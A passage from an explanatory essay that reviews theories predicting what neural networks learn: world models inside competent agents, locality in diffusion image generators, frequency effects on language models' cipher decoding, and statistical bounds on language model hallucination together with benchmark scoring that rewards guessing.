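An agent with some regret may switch a little early or late. If its regret can be as large as 0.1, the total probability of rain at the switch could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. If it switches at 0.375, we can then infer only that $p$ is between 0.12 and 0.28.

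Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, we can reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects an agent's score from its policies, if the agent is optimal under all such changes. If the agent has a small regret instead, the reconstruction's error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies.

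The theorem has three main assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the things that determine the score, just as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The best decision must depend on the environment. The third and most demanding assumption is that the agent does well under every change to any single variable, including variables it can't observe, and under every random mixture of such changes. The theorem also excludes rare environments whose particular numerical values happen to make a cause undetectable. An agent that copes with only some of the changes needs to contain only some of the causal knowledge.

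In the second theorem, by Richens and colleagues, the agent's goals vary instead of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state, which together with its action determines the probability of each next state. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

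To find the probability that an action in one state leads to another, Richens and colleagues imagine an agent that must return to the first state and try the action $n$ times. The agent can aim to arrive in the second state at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and the task is set up so that its early choices show which it has picked. A good agent picks the more likely option, so as $r$ increases, it switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$" near the typical number of arrivals. If an optimal agent with ten tries switches at three, the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.36. If it has 100 tries and switches at 30, the range shrinks to between 0.296 and 0.306.

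Suppose the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for every goal up to depth $n$. Richens and colleagues show that we can then estimate each probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.3$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is 0.07. For $P = 0.001$, it is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a competent agent can be quite wrong about rare events.

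An agent that pursues only immediate results does not need to contain a model. To get to the kitchen in one step, it has to know which action is most likely to lead there, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be inferred from the policy of an optimal agent of this kind.

They also tried the method on agents that violate the theorem's assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent they tested failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

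Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem, with different error bounds, to agents that choose partly at random and agents that can't see the whole state. He also needs far fewer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that an agent that is not competent in its real environment may still have a good policy for a different one. So we can't read a correct model from a policy unless we already have reason to think that the policy works.

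### Recoverable or used

In these theorems, an agent "encodes" a model if someone could calculate the model from the agent's responses to enough goals or changes. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

They nevertheless conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is right in the sense that an agent can't be competent at deep goals if its training left it with no information about the environment. But "model-free" usually means that an agent doesn't plan with an explicit model, and the theorem doesn't rule out such agents. The umbrella agent might store only the value of $q$ at which it should switch, without ever solving the equation we use to get $p = 0.2$.

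A limit on the agent's size can narrow this gap. The environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 probabilities to learn. If the agent has 100 tries, the proof's test for each probability uses 100 values of $r$, so a table of correct choices for these tests has 200,000 entries. A smaller agent could store only the 2,000 switching points, but these are practically the probabilities on another scale. A table for all possible goals would be too large to store, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes. An agent of limited size that handles every goal must therefore use something more compact, though not necessarily a list of probabilities that it consults when it plans.

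The same gap exists for predictors. A belief state depends only on the symbols so far, so if a network just kept a copy of its input, a powerful enough program could calculate the belief state from its activations. It means more if a linear formula can do so, because such a formula can't carry out the whole chain of updates itself. But this still doesn't show that later layers use the belief state. Shai and colleagues (2024) say they did not directly test whether the network performs Bayesian updating. Piotrowski and colleagues come closer, because they traced how attention builds the approximate beliefs.

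The most direct test is to change the representation and see whether the behaviour changes to match. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The board position determines which moves are legal from then on, so it plays the role of the belief state. They found a representation of the board in the activations and altered it as if a piece had changed colour. According to Richens and Everitt, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when that position was outside the training distribution. A network that stored the board without using it would have kept predicting moves for the original position.

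Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent responds correctly to such changes nearly amounts to assuming that it has a causal model. Li and colleagues avoid this problem because they observed the response instead of assuming it. Their experiment could have turned out otherwise, as another did when researchers moved a language model's activations around its circle of weekdays and the hour it predicted hardly changed.

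## Can the limits of an image generator predict the images it makes?

Like a predictor that tracks a belief state, a network that generates images has to infer something it can't observe, in this case the clean image behind a noisy one. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) worked out the best estimate of the clean image for a network that can use only part of the noisy image at a time. They then used this result to predict, image by image, what trained networks generate.

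Many image generators are *diffusion models*. Their builders train them by adding random noise to every pixel of an image and having the network estimate the original. The noise ranges from faint to overwhelming, and training minimizes the squared error of the estimate. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and use the network to estimate the clean image. The first estimate is poor, so they move the noisy image only slightly towards it, then compute a new estimate at a slightly lower noise level. They repeat this until no noise is left.

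The *score function* gives the direction in which a noisy image would have to change for its probability to rise fastest. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the score of a noisy image $y$ is

$$s(y) = \frac{\hat{x}(y) - y}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\hat{x}(y)$ is the average of all the clean images that could lie behind $y$, weighted by their probabilities. A network that has learned to remove noise as well as possible has therefore also learned the score. (Most models also rescale the image as they add noise. The formulas here leave this out.)

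### Why a perfect model could only copy

The network with the lowest loss always outputs $\hat{x}(y)$. When the training set is finite, the only clean images that could lie behind $y$ are the training images $x_i$, so

$$\hat{x}(y) = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|y-x_i|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that $y$ is a noisy version of training image $i$. If $y$ moves towards one training image, that image's weight rises, the estimate moves towards it, and the next step takes $y$ even closer. As the noise falls, one weight approaches 1 and the model generates that training image.

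We can see this with images of six pixels in a ring, where the last pixel is next to the first. Let 1 be bright and 0 dark, and let the training set be 110000 and 000110. Suppose that partway through, when $\sigma$ is 0.5, the noisy string is 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.0. Its squared distances from the two training strings are 1.19 and 1.59, which gives the first a probability of 0.69. The later steps increase this lead, and the result is 110000, even though the noisy string seems to contain two bright bars.

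Trained diffusion models often generate images that are far from anything in their training data. Anything new in these images must come from whatever keeps the network from reaching the lowest possible loss. Either the network's class F doesn't contain the ideal score function, or training doesn't find it.

### Pixels that see only a patch

Kamb and Ganguli considered two properties of convolutional networks. The first is *translational equivariance*, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the network applies the same filters everywhere. The second is *locality*, which means that the output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it.

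To find the best score under these restrictions, we can use the fact that the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is always the average given the available information. A pixel that sees only its own patch should weight the training images by how well their patches match it. If every pixel must also follow the same rule, a pixel doesn't know where in the image it is, so it has to consider training patches from every position. With both restrictions, the best estimate for pixel $q$ is

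$$\hat{x}_q = \sum_p w_p\, p_0, \qquad w_p \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{|y_q-p|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $y_q$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, $p$ runs over all the patches in the training images, and $p_0$ is the central pixel of $p$. This has the same form as the ideal estimate, with patches in place of whole images.

Kamb and Ganguli call the resulting procedures "machines" because they turn noise into images without training. The table shows how many different strings each machine can produce in the example with patches three pixels wide.

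| Machine | What each pixel compares | Possible strings |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal score | The whole string with each training string | 2 |
| Equivariant score (ES) | The whole string with each training string in every shifted position | 6 |
| Local score (LS) | Its own patch with training patches from the same position | 4 |
| Equivariant local score (ELS) | Its own patch with training patches from any position | 29 |

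Every training string has one bar. The ES machine can only move that bar around the ring, but the LS machine can produce strings with two bars or none. In the noisy string above, the first pixel and its neighbours have the values 0.0, 0.9 and 0.8, which give 110000 a probability of 0.94 at that pixel. The fourth pixel and its neighbours have the values 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, which give 000110 a probability of 0.88 there. The LS machine updates each pixel using that pixel's own probabilities, and the result is 110110, which has two bars.

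Kamb and Ganguli prove that if a local machine settles on an image, each pixel has the same value as the centre of the training patch closest to the patch around it. They call such images *patch mosaics*. In the example, this rule excludes strings in which a bright pixel stands alone, because the patch 010 is equally close to training patches with different centre values. The ELS machine can produce any of the other 29 strings. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the size of the image, so even a tiny training set can yield many. In Kamb and Ganguli's own example, the training set contains one black image and one white image, and a local machine with patches of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch.

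Real convolutional networks are not perfectly equivariant, because they usually surround the image with zeros. For a pixel near the edge, these zeros provide information about its rough position. Kamb and Ganguli adjusted the ELS machine so that, for such a pixel, it uses only training patches at the same distance from the edge.

### Predicting individual images

The starting noise is the only random part of the process they used, so they could give the same noise to a trained network and to the ELS machine and compare the two images pixel by pixel. They tested two convolutional designs. The ResNet has eight layers, and each output pixel depends on at most 17 × 17 pixels of the input. The U-Net shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, so each output pixel can depend on the whole 32 × 32 image. The table gives the median $r^2$ over 100 images, where 1 is a perfect match. For comparison,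 it includes the ideal score machine, which only copies training images.

| Training images | ResNet: ELS | ResNet: ideal | U-Net: ELS | U-Net: ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR10) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

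The U-Net trained on faces is an exception, because the LS machine, with a median of 0.90, predicts its images better than the ELS machine does. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same places in every picture, so a pixel's position helps determine what it should show. The U-Net's wide receptive field lets it infer that position from the edges of the image, which the ResNet can't do near the centre.

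These figures come from networks that took 150 steps to produce each image. Most of the matches were worse when the networks took only 20 steps, and Kamb and Ganguli don't know why.

They also had to fit one quantity, the patch width at each step, to the networks. They compared the trained network's estimates with those of ELS machines using different patch widths, and chose the width that matched best. The chosen width starts large and shrinks to three pixels by the end. This is a small amount of fitting for a theory that predicts thousands of pixel values per image, but it means the theory doesn't predict how local the networks are.

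Kamb and Ganguli also tested the theory against ResNets trained with images that wrapped around at the edges. The digits turned into something more like a texture in both the networks' images and the theory's. The zeros around the image had apparently helped the network place a single digit in the middle. But the match for these digits was only 0.77.

The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs. The networks trained on clothing drew trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the ELS machine made many of the same mistakes when it started from the same noise. Late in the process, each pixel depends only on a patch less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can turn into a sleeve regardless of how many sleeves are already there. The LS machine drew two bars for the same reason.

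Many image generators use attention, which lets distant parts of an image affect one another, violating the assumption of locality. Kamb and Ganguli tested their theory on a U-Net with attention that someone else had trained on CIFAR10, using the patch widths they had fitted to the ResNet. The ELS machine's median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal score machine. In the largest group of images, the network seemed to have formed a recognisable object from part of the ELS machine's mosaic, often by separating it from a smoother background. The theory doesn't explain how attention does this.

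### Does locality come from the network or the images?

The shrinking patches are a problem for the claim that convolution makes these networks local. By the last steps, the ResNet behaves as if its patches were three pixels wide, although its design allows 17, and the U-Net could use the entire image. Something other than the design must explain why the networks use much smaller patches than they could.

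Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that correlations between pixels explain the locality. They start with the best linear denoiser, the *Wiener filter*, which extends the single-weight denoiser to whole images. The single-weight denoiser multiplied its input by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The Wiener filter multiplies the input by $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ along each principal component of the training images, where $v$ is the variance of the images in that direction.

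Suppose noise is added to an image with two pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation is 0.8. When the noise has variance 1, the best linear estimate of the first pixel is 0.40 times its own noisy value plus 0.24 times its neighbour's. When the noise variance is 0.01, the two weights are 0.97 and 0.02. The neighbour is useful when noise makes the pixel's own value unreliable, but it hardly matters when the noise is low. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at every noise level.

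In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels are strongly correlated and distant ones much less so. The Wiener filter for such photographs is therefore local, and it becomes more local as the noise falls. This explains the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure.

Convolution does not seem to be responsible for locality. Lukoianov and colleagues measured how much each input pixel affects the estimate for the central pixel in a U-Net and in a transformer, both trained on CIFAR10. The transformer has no convolution and can use any part of the image, but its pattern of sensitivity was similar to the U-Net's, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. In a U-Net trained on centred faces, the estimate for a pixel near one eye depended on a non-square region that extended beyond the pixel's surroundings, because the pixels of the two eyes are correlated.

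In their most direct test, they kept the network's design but changed the images, adding a faint letter W in a random colour to every photograph in CIFAR10 and training a new U-Net on the result. Once the noise was weak compared with the letter, the pixels the network was sensitive to formed a W, even though some were far apart. A theory in which convolution fixes the shape of the patches would not have predicted this.

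Lukoianov and colleagues then built their own predictor. It works like the LS machine, but for each pixel it compares only the pixels whose weight in the Wiener filter is at least 2% of the largest weight. Nothing in it is fitted to a trained network, and it leaves out equivariance, which did not improve the predictions. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) similarly rewrites Kamb and Ganguli's machines as denoisers that use a mask of zeros and ones to select the pixels to compare, so the two theories differ mainly in how the mask is chosen.

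The next table shows how well each method predicted the images made by a U-Net without attention. The coefficient of determination, $r^2$, is negative if a prediction is worse than a constant.

| Predictor | CIFAR10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks calculated from pixel correlations | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's square patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
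| Ideal score machine | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The same network trained from a new random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Calculating the masks from the images worked better than fitting square patches to the network. But a second network predicted the first far better than any of the theories did, especially on digits, so much of what these networks have in common remains unexplained. We can't compare these numbers with Kamb and Ganguli's because they tested different networks and appear to have used a squared correlation, which can't be negative and ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast.

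Correlations between pixels can't fully explain locality, because the ideal score machine uses the same images but isn't local and only copies them. Lukoianov and colleagues derive locality by assuming that a network's sensitivity is the same for every input image, which makes the network linear. This assumption concerns the class F or training rather than the photographs.

They justify it by pointing out that when the noise is low, the noisy training examples cover only small regions around the training images. The loss therefore barely constrains what a network does with a slightly noisy picture that isn't in the training set. The ideal score machine replaces such a picture with the nearest training image, while a trained network keeps most of it and removes the noise. The network's behavior reflects an inductive bias that the images alone don't explain. Both theories need something that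 stops the network from learning the ideal score. They differ on what then determines which pixels matter, and the transformer and the W are good evidence that the images do.

### The same images, different networks

Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, ran the opposite experiment. They made small changes to a U-Net and used the same 1,000 faces from CelebA and the same starting noise for every network.

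| Change to the U-Net | Images |
|---|---|
| None (it shrinks the image three times) | New and fairly realistic faces |
| Shrinks the image four times, so each pixel sees more | Mostly copies of training images |
| Shrinks the image twice, so each pixel sees less | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (numbers per position) | Blurred faces |
| Image wraps around at the edges | Features ignore their position in the image |

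All five networks learned from the same faces, so pixel correlations alone can't explain these differences. The width of each pixel's view is the same in the first network and the last two, so it can't explain every difference. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if the inductive bias of its design suits the images.

This result may not apply to larger models, because 1,000 images are much easier to memorise than millions, and Levine and Weiss acknowledge that their training set is small. Lukoianov and colleagues accept that the design affects image quality, so the experiment doesn't contradict their explanation of the W. But it does count against treating the design as secondary, since adding one stage of shrinking was enough to make the model produce copies instead of new faces.

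Levine and Weiss's theorems suggest a better way to separate the effects of the denoiser's limits from those of the training images. They prove that if the denoiser is a polynomial of degree $d$, the distribution of its images depends only on the first $2d$ moments of the training images, which are averages of products of up to $2d$ pixel values. A linear denoiser has degree 1, so its images depend only on the average of each pixel and the correlations between pairs of pixels. To check this, they trained a linear denoiser on faces, used it to generate a second training set, and trained another linear denoiser on that set. The two denoisers produced nearly identical images from the same noise, although only the first was trained on real faces.

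Similarly, Kamb and Ganguli's result implies that a convolutional network with a fixed view can use only the distribution of patches in its training images. The network's design determines which statistics of those images can affect its output, so to predict the effect of changing the images, we need to know whether the change alters one of those statistics. Two sets of faces with the same pixel correlations are interchangeable for a linear denoiser but may not be for a U-Net.

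Levine and Weiss have no such theorem for the U-Net itself. Even for the local machines, calculating which image a particular noise input produces is easier than calculating how likely each image is. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cautions that estimates assembled from overlapping patches need not be the exact score of any distribution over whole images.

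Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, therefore try to predict something simpler than the images, which is how much can be learned about one pixel from another as the image forms. The ELS machine has to compare every patch with every patch in the training set, and they wanted a theory in which the training images matter only through a few numbers. The pixels start as independent noise. Neogi and Iqbal assume that the network is local and equivariant, and that the images have no preferred direction and would be equally likely with bright and dark swapped. Under these assumptions, in two dimensions, only two terms in the equation for how the image changes matter over long distances early in the process.

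The theory predicts that information spreads between pixels as in Brownian motion, roughly the way a drop of ink spreads through still water. Neogi and Iqbal report this pattern in networks trained on a simple artificial grid and on handwritten digits. Such a prediction requires far less information about the training set than the ELS machine does, but it can't specify which digit the network will draw.

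## Can the training objective explain what language models get wrong?

We can trace an image generator's three-sleeved top to the small patches that each pixel depends on. Researchers have tried to explain language models' mistakes in a similar way, starting from the models' main training task, predicting the next word. Their method comes from the psychologist John Anderson, who called it *rational analysis* in 1990. Researchers specify a system's goal, its environment and the limits it works under, work out the best behaviour under those conditions, and compare that with what the system does.

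Anderson applied it to human memory. If searching memory takes effort, the facts we are most likely to need should be the easiest to retrieve. In 1991, Anderson and Lael Schooler counted words in *New York Times* headlines. The longer ago a word had last appeared, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and this probability fell along a curve much like the one for human memory. Forgetting may therefore suit the environment we live in.

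### Next-word prediction and simple ciphers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* ("autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction). The goal (L in the general argument) is to predict the next word, the environment (D) is Internet text, and the limits (F) are those of a transformer. Ku and colleagues present the study as an analysis at Marr's computational level.

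One of the tasks was to decode a *shift cipher*, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". The task has exactly one right answer, so it shouldn't matter whether that answer is a common sentence or a strange one. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output is the one that maximises

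$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor, the *likelihood*, measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. The second, the *prior*, is how probable the candidate is as a piece of text. A perfect decoder gives every wrong answer a likelihood of zero, so the prior has no effect. A decoder that makes occasional errors gives some wrong answers a small likelihood, and a large prior can offset that small likelihood.

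For example, suppose the right answer contains "chanted", which differs from "changed" by one letter when both are in code. A model might give the coded word a likelihood of 0.95 under "chanted" and 0.05 under "changed". If "changed" is 100 times as probable in that sentence, the model should answer "changed" with probability 0.84. If "changed" had been the right answer, the same model would have been correct with probability above 0.999. GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence about names that people had chanted for security reasons.

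So the prediction depends on the model falling short of the lowest possible loss. The general argument was about networks that come close to minimising the loss, whereas McCoy and colleagues used the training objective to work out in which direction an imperfect network will err.

They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks, because they have had less training in estimating the likelihood. The probability of the input should matter less than that of the output, because networks can usually handle new inputs. Input probability should matter a lot only if the model can't work out the answer from the input and needs to have seen that input before.

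To vary the probability of the output, the researchers took sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones, and shuffled the result. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the probable sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

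To test the effect of how common a task is, they compared pairs of tasks of similar difficulty:

| Task | GPT-4 | Variant | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort in reverse | 32% |
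| Sort numbers from low to high | 82% | Sort from high to low | 80% |

In the first four rows, the task on the left is much more common on the Internet. Puzzle forums use a shift of 13 to hide hints, and multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last two rows are the most convincing. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but they mention the two orders for numbers about equally often. If reversing an order were difficult in itself, there should have been a gap in accuracy for numbers too.

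McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to five models. The probability of the output had a significant effect in nearly every case, with one exception being Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, none of which it decoded. The probability of the input had little effect on most tasks but a large one when models had to give public figures' birthdays. This fits the prediction, since nobody can work out a birthday from a name.

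When GPT-4 had to decode a message with an unfamiliar shift of 10, it once answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be" instead of a sentence about a university professor. If a model can hardly tell which answers fit the message, its likelihoods are nearly equal and its answer depends mainly on the prior, which favours famous quotations. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to study the prior by itself. The model has to name the shift used in a message that gives no useful evidence of what the shift was, so its answers should show which shifts the prior favours.

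The analysis predicted the direction of these effects and which would be stronger, but not their size. It also failed to predict one result. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 51% with a shift of 13, even though 13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggested that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mixture of documents. This is possible, but the test is weaker if we can adjust the frequencies after seeing the results.

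Counting words on the Internet can't show that frequency causes the difference, because common and rare tasks may differ in other ways. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing training runs that differed only in how often an added task appeared. The networks learned tasks in order of frequency, and larger networks learned the rarer ones much better than smaller networks did. But when the researchers presented the same number of examples in bunches, with longer gaps between bunches, the networks ended with a higher loss on the task. The loss function and the frequency were the same in these runs, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

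The experiments support an explanation based on the training data better than one based on the particular loss, next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models text would probably favour probable outputs, and that any system that learns from statistics would probably do better at common tasks. People also show something similar. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgements of whether an argument is logically valid.

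### What remains in reasoning models

GPT-4 had to answer these questions directly. Newer *reasoning models* write out intermediate steps first, and their developers train them further by rewarding good solutions. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models.

The model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is wider, at 45 percentage points compared with 38 for GPT-4. The model also wrote more intermediate text when the answer was improbable.

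The effect of task frequency had almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview joined the first letters of words correctly every time and the second letters 99.9% of the time. The effect reappeared in harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with "i". In the cipher task, o1-preview handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did worse with 12, the rarer shift, when the answer was improbable. Even when it was equally accurate on a common task and a rare one, it sometimes used much more text for the rare one.

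McCoy and colleagues had reasons to expect either result. Training on reasoning might remove the effects, while next-word prediction, which was probably also part of o1's training, might preserve them. The finding that both kinds of training influence o1's behavior is plausible, but their analysis didn't predict how much of each effect would remain.

A later model did better still on rare shifts. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on all 25 possible shifts, using single seven-letter words and asking for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o averaged 80%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini averaged between 94% and 98%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. Even if the best of these runs had been perfect on the three common shifts, it must have averaged at least 98% on the other 22. (Another prompt cut the same model's score to 25%, which Chen and colleagues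 blame on wrongly formatted answers.)

So task frequency now makes little difference to accuracy on easy ciphers. The effect of an improbable answer may be more persistent. Chen and colleagues used only probable words, so we can't tell from their results whether that effect has disappeared. The 45-point gap for o1-preview may not hold for current models, since o1-preview dates from September 2024.

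### Why a well-fitted model makes false statements

Birthdays are also the main example in an argument about *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that training a model to match the distribution of text will produce such errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

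Their proof compares producing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, and so are true, and the other half are false ones chosen at random. Suppose each question has $V$ valid answers and $E$ false ones. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/E$. Kalai and colleagues show that

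$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{V}{E} - \delta.$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err$_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test. The last term, $\delta$, measures *miscalibration* as the difference between the share of the training text and the share of its own output that the model would accept.

We can see why this holds by considering the two mistakes a model can make on the test:

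- It can accept false statements. Each one it accepts has a probability above $1/E$, so if it accepts a tenth of the false answers, it generates them at least a tenth of the time.
- It can reject true statements. If it rejects a fifth of the training text and is calibrated, a fifth of its own output must also consist of answers with a probability of at most $1/E$. The $V$ valid answers can account for at most $V/E$ of that output, so the rest is false.

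Adding the two shares gives twice the error rate on the test, because each kind of statement makes up half of it.

Suppose that 20% of questions are about people whose birthdays never appeared in training. The model can do no better than assign each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date for these people, including the true one. It misclassifies 20% of the true statements and none of the false ones, so its error rate on the test is 10%. With one valid answer per question and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 0.2 − 1/364, or 19.7%. The model's actual error rate when answering questions is 19.9%, slightly below 20% because a random guess is right one time in 365.

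We should expect $\delta$ to be small because, if a model put too much or too little probability on the answers above the threshold, training could lower the loss by scaling all their probabilities down or up together. The argument therefore needs only that training has made this one adjustment, which is much more plausible than that it has nearly minimised the loss. There is some evidence that training does this. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right before OpenAI trained it further with reinforcement learning, and matched less well afterwards.

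As with image generators, a perfect language model would behave differently from real ones. It would match the distribution of true text exactly and so never make a false statement, but it would need far too much data.

### Facts that appear once

To apply the bound, we need to know how often facts will come up that were not in the training data. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the training data alone. Suppose the data contains 100 statements of people's birthdays, and 20 of them are about people mentioned only once. If we set aside one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 99 don't mention that person. So there is about a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

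*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, used this idea to set a lower bound on hallucinations. The 2025 version adds questions and the answer "I don't know". If facts are arbitrary, meaning that no pattern would let anyone guess them, then with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

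where sr is the share of the $N$ training statements whose subject appears only once. Statements that a model saw once may well be among those it gets right. They matter because their number tells us how many facts it never saw.

The third term makes the theorem weak for small collections of facts. With a share of 20% and $\delta = 0$, the theorem guarantees nothing for 10,000 birthdays, because the third term alone is 0.9. It guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million birthdays and at least 18.0% for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate of at most 20.1% for 100 million, so the 18.0% bound can't be raised much.

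Some errors don't involve a missing fact. DeepSeek-V3 was also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out and correctly counts one. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to the limits of the class of models. Their simplest example is a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence is too far back. If both are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

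Nothing in these bounds is fitted to a model's behaviour. But people knew that models hallucinate before anyone derived the bounds, so the existence of hallucinations is weak evidence for the theory. The link between hallucinations and facts that appear only once in the training data is a real prediction. The 20% share is only an illustration. To predict a particular model's error rate, we would have to count such facts in its training data.

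### Abstaining, looking things up and guessing

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model could say "I don't know". A program that used a database and a calculator to answer a fixed set of questions, and said "I don't know" to all others, would never hallucinate. Their theorem implies only that such a program isn't calibrated to ordinary text.

Abstaining raises a model's training loss when the training text always states a date. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, its loss on an unfamiliar birthday is ln 365, or 5.9. If it instead gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest over the dates, its loss is 8.2. In the example with 20% unfamiliar birthdays, abstaining this often would reduce the error rate from 20% to 2%. This is consistent with the theorem because $\delta$ rises to 0.18. Next-word prediction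 therefore discourages the more honest answer, but later training can reward it.

A model can also look facts up. If a search finds the right page, the input contains the birthday and the model can identify the true date, so the bound drops to about zero for that question. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which search reduced hallucinations, but add that it may not help with miscounted letters and doesn't settle how a model should respond when the search finds nothing.

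Hallucinations persist even after builders train models to avoid them, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are tested. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, even a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when unsure.

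The paper proposes that each question state a confidence level $t$, with one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. The penalty is 9 points for $t = 0.9$ and 3 points for $t = 0.75$. The paper gives 2 points for $t = 0.75$, but that would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above about 67%.

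This explanation concerns a different objective than the theorem does, and the evidence for it is weaker. That evidence consists of a survey of benchmarks and an argument about incentives. A stronger test would train the same model under each scoring method and compare how often each version makes things up.

### When networks memorise and when they generalise

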